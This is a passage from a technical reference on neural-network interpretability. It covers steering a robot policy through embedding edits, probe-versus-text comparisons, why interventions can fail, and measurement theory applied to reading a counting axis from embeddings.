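To steer the robot, they edited only the embedding entering the action head and left the simulated scene unchanged. A toy robot shows why the probe for the current value is the wrong choice for steering. Let its embedding be (*h*, *t*), where *h* is the hand's current height and *t* is the height it should reach, and let the action head move the hand up by *t* − *h*. The probe for current height is (1, 0). Adding 1 along that direction makes the hand seem higher than it is, so the head raises it by 1 less and the hand ends up lower. The direction that raises the hand's final height is (−1, 1), and we can find it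 only by looking at how the head uses each entry.

Jeong and colleagues calculate this direction with the chain rule:

v = Jᵀ(Lᵀz)

The vector Lᵀz gives the predicted effect of each number in *S* on the quantity, and *J* gives how much each of those numbers changes when an entry of the embedding changes. Changing each entry slightly and running the action head again gives *J* without using the simulator.

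They tested seven quantities at 20 new moments each. For comparison, they used the simulator to find the best local direction. The largest positive and negative edits were each 4% of the embedding's length, and the table gives the median difference between their effects in millimetres. For distances, a positive number means the objects end up closer together.

| Quantity after the movements | Simulator's direction | Probe through the action head | Same probe without the head | Probe for current value | Random |
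|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of gripper | +9.5 | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Height of white mug | +12.9 | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Height of yellow-and-white mug | +11.6 | +11.2 | +5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug to its plate | +12.3 | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow-and-white mug to its plate | +12.4 | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Gripper to white mug | +9.0 | +8.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
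| Gripper to yellow-and-white mug | +9.4 | +9.3 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

Pushing the embedding along the simulator's direction steadily increased the quantity at all 140 moments, with median shifts of 9 to 13 mm. The probe carried through the action head did so at 138 moments and had nearly the same effect. The size of the shifts is more convincing than their steadiness, because random directions also produced a steady increase at 40 to 52% of moments. They did so this often because the response to a small push is usually close to a straight line, and about half of such lines slope upwards.

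Small shifts can add up. In one run, Jeong and colleagues doubled the size of the edit and applied it every time the robot planned its next movements. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 9 cm from the white mug with a positive edit, 11.8 cm away with no edit and 20 cm away with a negative edit. When they targeted the yellow-and-white mug instead, the robot still went for the white one first, but its path bent by a few centimetres.

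This is strong evidence that a probe can help control the robot, at least for one model and one simulated task, but weaker evidence that the network uses an internal estimate of the distance. Carrying the probe through the action head finds a change to the embedding that produces useful movements, and such a change could exist even if the network normally computed its movements on some other basis. The probe for the current value is more informative on this question. Pushing the white mug's apparent position towards its plate left the mug further away at all 20 moments, as if the robot were compensating, like the toy robot. Jeong and colleagues suggest this explanation but haven't tested it.

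### Joint angles through a probe and through text

Researchers often compare a probe's reading with the model's own answer. Shkolnikov (2026) did this for the angles of finger joints in photographs of hands. The best text answers came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and had an average error of 20.0°, 2.7 times the 7.3° error of a probe on the same model's embeddings. The best probe had an error of 6.1°, but it read SigLIP 2, an image encoder that doesn't write text.

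| Method | Model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | SigLIP 2 | 6.1° |
| Probe | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.3° |
| Text, direct question | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.3° |
| Text, three worked examples | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.0° |
| Text, after light fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.5° |
| Text, after light fine-tuning | Gemma 3 4B | 6.5° |

The angles don't vary much in these photographs, with a standard deviation of 13 to 16° for four of the fingers and 5° for the thumb. If they roughly follow a bell curve, always guessing each finger's average would give an error of about 10°. The probes therefore improve on that guess by only three or four degrees, and the text answers are worse than it. The comparison between the probes and the text answers is also uneven, because the probes learned the usual range of angles from 6,400 labelled pictures while the text model saw three examples.

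The gap shows that the embeddings contain information about the angles that the text answers leave out. It doesn't show that the model ignores this information, which it might use to tell a fist from an open hand without being able to state the angles in degrees. The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the angles, either. Shkolnikov ran no interventions, and the probes read embeddings from a prompt that asked the models only to describe the hand.

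Fine-tuning on 2,000 pictures closed most of the gap, which Shkolnikov takes as evidence that the models already had the information about the angles but lacked training in expressing it. But fine-tuning also changed the embeddings. In the original Gemma 3, the probe's R² fell from 0.51 at the first language layer to 0.20 at layer 28, compared with 0.31 at layer 28 after fine-tuning. The original model may therefore have lost much of the information before the layers that produce the answer. A researcher could test whether it used what remained by shifting the embeddings along the axis for one finger and checking whether the model's description of the hand changes.

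### When an edit has no effect

A flat plot can mean that the network doesn't use the quantity, but several other explanations are possible.

**The network may hold redundant copies of the quantity.** If the answer is the average of two copies of a count, raising one copy by 4 raises the answer by only 2. If the answer is the larger of the two, raising one copy raises the answer but lowering it does nothing, so a response in only one direction can be a sign of redundant copies. Editing all likely copies together addresses the problem. Ding's attempt to turn the camera in generated pictures probably failed for a similar reason.

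**Later layers may overwrite the edited value** by computing the quantity again from the input or from nearby words. To counteract this, Heinzerling and Inui edited five consecutive layers and up to four neighbouring pieces of text at once. This worked better than editing a single layer.

**The edit may be in the wrong layer.** In Huang and Chang's counting network, probes could read the count from the summary embedding with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that embedding changed the answer only in the final layers. They suggest that the patches were still sending it new information, which would have replaced the copied value. Edits to the object patches, however, came too late in the final layers. Cacioli's number comparisons also responded less to edits in the layers with the clearest geometry, so a researcher should try every layer before drawing a conclusion.

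**The edit may push the embedding outside its normal range.** On the half circle described earlier, the amount 5 has the embedding (0, 1) and 9 has (0.95, 0.31). Moving 5 along the straight axis until its first coordinate matches 9's gives (0.95, 1), which is off the curve. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple case that swapping single coordinates between inputs will eventually produce points outside the normal range. Large steps make this worse. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that moderate pushes along a count axis improved counting in vision-language models, but stronger ones harmed it.

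An edit that moves an embedding outside its normal range can also change the answer when the network doesn't use the quantity. For example, the first entry of an embedding might be the count and the second always 0, with the answer depending only on the second, so the network never uses the count. If we replace the coordinate of a two-object picture along the diagonal axis (0.71, 0.71) with that of a six-object picture, we add 2 to both entries. This turns (2, 0) into (4, 2), and the answer changes. The new coordinate is within its normal range, but the second entry isn't. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a debate over how often such dormant pathways mislead researchers in practice. Measuring how far the edited embedding lies from natural ones would detect the problem in this example.

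**The network may have no stored quantity to edit.** In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks on sequence tasks that depend on number. They found through interventions that some recurrent networks keep a running count. They also proved that transformers with too few attention layers can't rely on a running count, so those networks have to solve the task another way.

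A failed edit is stronger evidence that the network doesn't use a direction when another edit in the same place succeeds. Emneby and colleagues found that editing along their trained direction changed the birth decade, while editing along the unpenalised probe's direction at the same layer did nothing. Repair, redundant copies or a badly chosen layer would have affected both edits. The researchers then searched combinations of the 100 components with the most weight in the failed probe, and found no direction that worked.

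## Decide what kind of quantity the reading is

Equal distances along an axis can correspond to unequal amounts, even when the axis gives accurate counts and editing an embedding along it changes the network's answer. It can also be unclear whether the coordinate represents number for the network or just varies with number. Measurement theory addresses the first problem, and philosophical accounts of representation address the second.

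### What order alone supports

According to Stevens's check, a scale that still serves its purpose after you square all its values isn't an interval scale. Suppose pictures of one, two and three objects have the coordinates 1, 2 and 3. Squaring them gives 1, 4 and 9, which are in the same order but no longer equally spaced.

The definition of a monotonic representation in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* passes this check. It requires larger amounts to lie further along a direction but doesn't specify how much further, so it defines an ordinal scale.

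Stevens also warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. If the coordinate grows as n^0.83, the empty picture is at 0 and a picture of 20 objects is at 12.0. Their average coordinate, 6.0, corresponds to 8.7 objects instead of 10. The researcher should therefore convert coordinates on a curved axis into amounts before averaging them.

### Joining amounts

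Order doesn't determine spacing. According to Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, the extra structure can come from an operation that adds amounts or from objects with several independent components. Length is the standard example of addition, because we can compare two rods side by side and also lay them end to end. If a∘b is the rod made by joining *a* and *b*, we want numbers that satisfy

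f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when *a* is at least as long as *b*

f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b)

Such numbers exist only if the rods behave in certain ways, most of which we can check without assigning any numbers. Luce and Suppes list the conditions in *Representational Measurement Theory*. Joining rods in a different order must give the same length, and adding the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer. Joining a rod to a copy of itself must give a longer one, and enough copies of a short rod must eventually match any long one. If these conditions hold and small enough rods exist, the numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit. A ruler works this way, since its marks show how many copies of a small length fit into a larger one.

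Counting fits this account. Luce and Suppes imagine objects that all balance one another on a pair of scales. Two separate collections of these objects together balance a third exactly when the third has as many objects as the two combined. Luce and Suppes classify counting as an *absolute* scale, because even its unit is fixed.

The numbers don't have to combine by ordinary addition, however. Luce and Suppes discuss scales on which joining two amounts gives the sum of their values minus a multiple of their product. A saturating unit in a network could behave like this. Suppose each new object closes a tenth of the gap between the unit's response and its maximum of 1, so that the response to *n* objects is s(n) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Then

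s(n + m) = s(n) + s(m) − s(n)s(m)

The response s is 0.65 for ten objects and 0.88 for twenty, so the second ten add much less than the first. But −ln(1 − s) equals 0.105n, where n is the number of objects, so each object adds the same amount to this quantity. We can therefore calculate the number of objects from the response, even though equal differences in response don't correspond to equal numbers of objects.

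### Trade-offs when nothing can be joined

Two photographs cannot be joined into one that is twice as beautiful. The physicist Norman Campbell concluded from similar cases that psychology had no measurement at all. As Luce and Suppes summarize his argument, measurement needs an empirical test, only a joining operation can provide one, and psychology has no such operation. They agree that a test is necessary but deny that it must involve joining.

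Their main alternative is *additive conjoint measurement*, which applies when two factors affect the same attribute. For example, the loudness of a tone depends on its intensity and its frequency. Suppose the same change of frequency exactly offsets either a drop in intensity from level 3 to level 2 or a drop from level 2 to level 1. If the two factors contribute separately to loudness, the two intensity steps must be equal in loudness.

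To test whether the contributions add, take three intensities *a*, *b* and *c* and three frequencies *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose a listener finds (a, z) as loud as (c, y), and (c, x) as loud as (b, z). If A is the contribution of intensity and X that of frequency, then

A(a) + X(z) = A(c) + X(y)

A(c) + X(x) = A(b) + X(z)

Adding these equations and cancelling the shared terms gives A(a) + X(x) = A(b) + X(y), so the listener should also find (a, x) as loud as (b, y). This is the *Thomsen condition*. The listener only judges which tones are equally loud, but if some further conditions also hold, these judgments are enough to construct an interval scale.

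### Michell's objection

An attribute might fail such tests. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argues that scientists have to show that an attribute is quantitative before they devise ways to measure it. Intelligence or an attitude may not be made up of amounts that can be added together.

Michell blames the neglect of this question partly on Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. A rule can assign numerals to anything. In a university's psychology library, Michell found 44 books that defined measurement, and 39 of the definitions had this form. None resembled the definition used in physics, where measuring an amount means finding its ratio to a unit.

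Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defend *item response theory*, a family of models used to analyse tests. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability θ minus the question's difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Because ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard this model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error. They concede that no test of the model isolates the assumption that ability is a quantity, because a bad fit could also mean that the questions draw on several abilities or that the curve has the wrong shape. But they point out that scientists always test hypotheses in combination, and researchers regularly reject models of this kind when they fit badly.

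Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replies that a good fit is weak evidence, because these models can also fit when the attribute is only ordered. Michell had built a set of attitude statements with only an ordinal structure, and people's responses fitted one such model almost perfectly. A serious test needs a prediction that depends on the attribute being a quantity, not just on its order. Michell also argues that the Rasch model gets all its information about distances from the assumed shape of the random errors. Without errors, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability at least equals the question's difficulty.

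Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that no assumption can be tested against data on its own, but this doesn't supply the prediction needed to distinguish a quantity from an ordering. Vessonen argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that the two approaches can contribute to good measurement in different ways.

For embedding axes, the objection is stronger for some properties than for others. It doesn't threaten number, because we can show that number is a quantity by joining collections, without relying on any network. Aesthetic ratings are open to the objection because they may only put photographs in order. In that case, a high forward R² shows that the probe's predictions match the raters' scores closely, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

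Michell's point about errors applies to any researcher who spaces amounts along an axis by how often the network confuses them. Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, did much the same for human sensation in 1860 by treating just noticeable differences as equal steps. Luce and Suppes object that Fechner gave no empirical reason for assuming these differences were equal.

### Testing the counting axis for additivity

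Kondapaneni and Perona didn't test whether their axis is additive, and the reasoning in this subsection is this reference's own. A "put" adds an object to a scene, so placing *m* objects in a scene that already contains *n* is a joining operation. Let f(n) be the average coordinate of pictures with *n* objects. If equal distances mean equal amounts, adding *m* objects must move the coordinate equally far from any starting point:

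f(n + m) − f(n) = f(m) − f(0)

When m = 1, this requires every object to add the same distance as the first. The next table gives the results of this test for four possible coordinates, where 1.00 is perfect.

| Coordinate | Tenth object's step, relative to the first object's | Second ten objects' step, relative to the first ten's |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n^0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| n^0.83 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
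| ln(n + 1) | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The power 0.83 describes human judgments. The network's underestimates suggest a power nearer 0.95, which is harder to tell from a straight line.

Groups of ten objects make a better test than single objects, even though single objects show the larger proportional change. Suppose the readings for pictures with the same number of objects have a standard deviation of 0.6, in units of the first object's step, and the researcher averages 150 pictures for each number. If the reading grows as the number of objects to the power 0.95, the tenth object's step is 0.15 shorter than the first, which is less than twice the standard error of 0.085. The second ten objects add 0.61 less than the first ten, which is more than five times the standard error of 0.11.

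The researcher should also join individual pictures, because averages can hide a worse failure. If picture A has a higher coordinate than picture B, adding the same squares to both should leave A higher. This can fail if the axis measures density, the number of squares divided by the area of their envelope. Suppose A has four squares in an envelope of area 1, and B has six squares in an envelope of area 3. Their readings are 4 and 2. Adding three squares in the far corners stretches both envelopes to an area of 9, and the readings become 0.78 and 1.00, which reverses the order. Rescaling the coordinate with an increasing function can't repair this, because it preserves the order both before and after the squares are added. In a real network, reversals would have to occur more often than noise alone would produce to count as evidence of this failure.

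### A curved axis can still measure number

An instrument doesn't have to be additive to measure an additive quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes Brian Ellis's *associative* measurement, in which one ordered property indicates another, as the volume of mercury indicates temperature. An embedding axis works the same way. Counting establishes the amounts, and calibration links them to coordinates. On the n^0.83 axis, raising each coordinate to the power 1/0.83 gives the correct count.

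The correction changes the reading but not the axis. Moving an embedding one unit along the axis adds one object if it starts at the coordinate for zero objects, but 1.8 objects if it starts at the coordinate for ten. A researcher who edits embeddings therefore has to use the calibration function to choose each new coordinate instead of adding a fixed amount.

Later layers receive the raw coordinate too. Suppose an action classifier subtracts one coordinate from another and outputs "put" when the difference is above 0.65. On the n^0.83 axis, it detects the addition of each of the first four objects but misses the fifth, which adds only 0.64. A researcher could still recover every count from a calibrated reading, but that reading doesn't show what the network can do with simple sums and differences, which is affected by whether the raw axis is additive.

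### When a coordinate represents number

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Most proposals involve some combination of information, use, structure and the possibility of error.

Fred Dretske started from information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the ring count depends on the age, whether or not anyone looks at them. A coordinate that varies reliably with number meets this condition, but so do many other things. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* points out that if different inputs always produce different embeddings, anything one can extract from the input one can also extract from the embedding. It is therefore more useful to ask how easily one can extract it.

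Ruth Millikan put more weight on use, arguing that what a signal represents depends on the systems that respond to it and on the conditions under which their responses succeed. A beaver's tail splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, because the other beavers' dive for safety is useful only when there is danger. Dretske, by contrast, held that a state must have carried the relevant information while it was acquiring its function. Intervening on a network's state provides evidence that the network uses it, but doesn't determine what the state is used for.

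Other accounts require internal states to be related to each other in the same way as the things they represent. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, now prefers to call this match a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure but can send several states to the same content. This suits a counting axis, where pictures of five squares have slightly different coordinates but all stand for five, whereas an isomorphism would allow only one coordinate for each number.

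Mallory adds that what philosophers call structural representation requires both a matching structure and some operation in the network that uses the relations between states. Attention, in which a language model multiplies embeddings to compare positions in a text, is such an operation. Corey Maley rejects Mallory's distinction between structural representation and analogue representation, in which the states simply mirror an ordered structure in the world.

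The disagreement affects how we should describe the "put" and "take" network. Within the training range, its classifier has little to compare except positions along the line, so it very probably uses them. Beyond three objects, the classifier becomes less reliable, and mostly the researcher compares the coordinates. By Mallory's criterion, there is good evidence that the network structurally represents the first few numbers, but beyond them it mainly has an ordered structure that it hardly uses.

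### Why a calibrated reading can be wrong

A coordinate of 17.0 is the result of multiplying an embedding by an axis. Unless the arithmetic is wrong, the coordinate can't be wrong, just as the height of a mercury column can't be. Once a researcher calibrates the axis and reads the coordinate as "10 objects", the reading is a claim about the picture, and it is false if the picture contains 12.

The error in a reading depends on both the coordinate and the calibration. Suppose that, using the first object's step as the unit, a picture of 16 objects gives a reading of 14.0 and a picture of 18 gives 16.6. Both readings are too low. A calibration with a power of 0.95 would turn the same coordinates into readings of 16.1, which is almost correct, and 19.2, which is too high.

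For large numbers, the standard of correctness comes from the researcher's calibration, so a reading of 14.0 for a picture of 16 objects wouldn't show that the network itself mistook 16 for 14. Its training rewarded correct action labels and never set a correct value for a single picture. The network can make a mistake by the standard of its training, for instance by placing a picture of two objects where pictures of three normally lie and then labeling a "shake" as a "put". Dretske and Millikan both use the idea of a function to explain error, and training is the most obvious source of a function here. Kondapaneni and Perona suggest that a learner could set the unit using its own "put" actions. Such a learner would have its own standard for large numbers, but the network they tested has no part that does this.

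### Which claims the evidence permits

Evidence for one claim about an axis doesn't automatically support the others. For instance, Emneby and colleagues' best-fitting probe for birth years had no effect on the model's answers. The table therefore lists the evidence for each claim separately, using number as the example.

| Evidence | Permitted claim | "Put" and "take" network |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates follow the order of left-out amounts, and tests have ruled out the likely confounds | The coordinate "is ordered by" number | Supported up to 30 squares |
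| A calibration gives accurate amounts on new inputs, with a stated error and range | The axis "estimates" number "in units" of one object | Supported, with errors of 10 to 15% |
| Reverse R² is close to its ceiling and well above that of the untrained network | Number "is a main axis of" the embedding | Likely, but the comparison with the extractor before action training is missing |
| Graded edits move the output in the predicted direction, far more than control edits do | The coordinate "is used as" an order of numbers | Likely from zero to three, but untested by intervention |
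| Graded edits also change the output by the predicted amount | The coordinate "is used as" an amount | Untested, and the three action labels can't show it directly |
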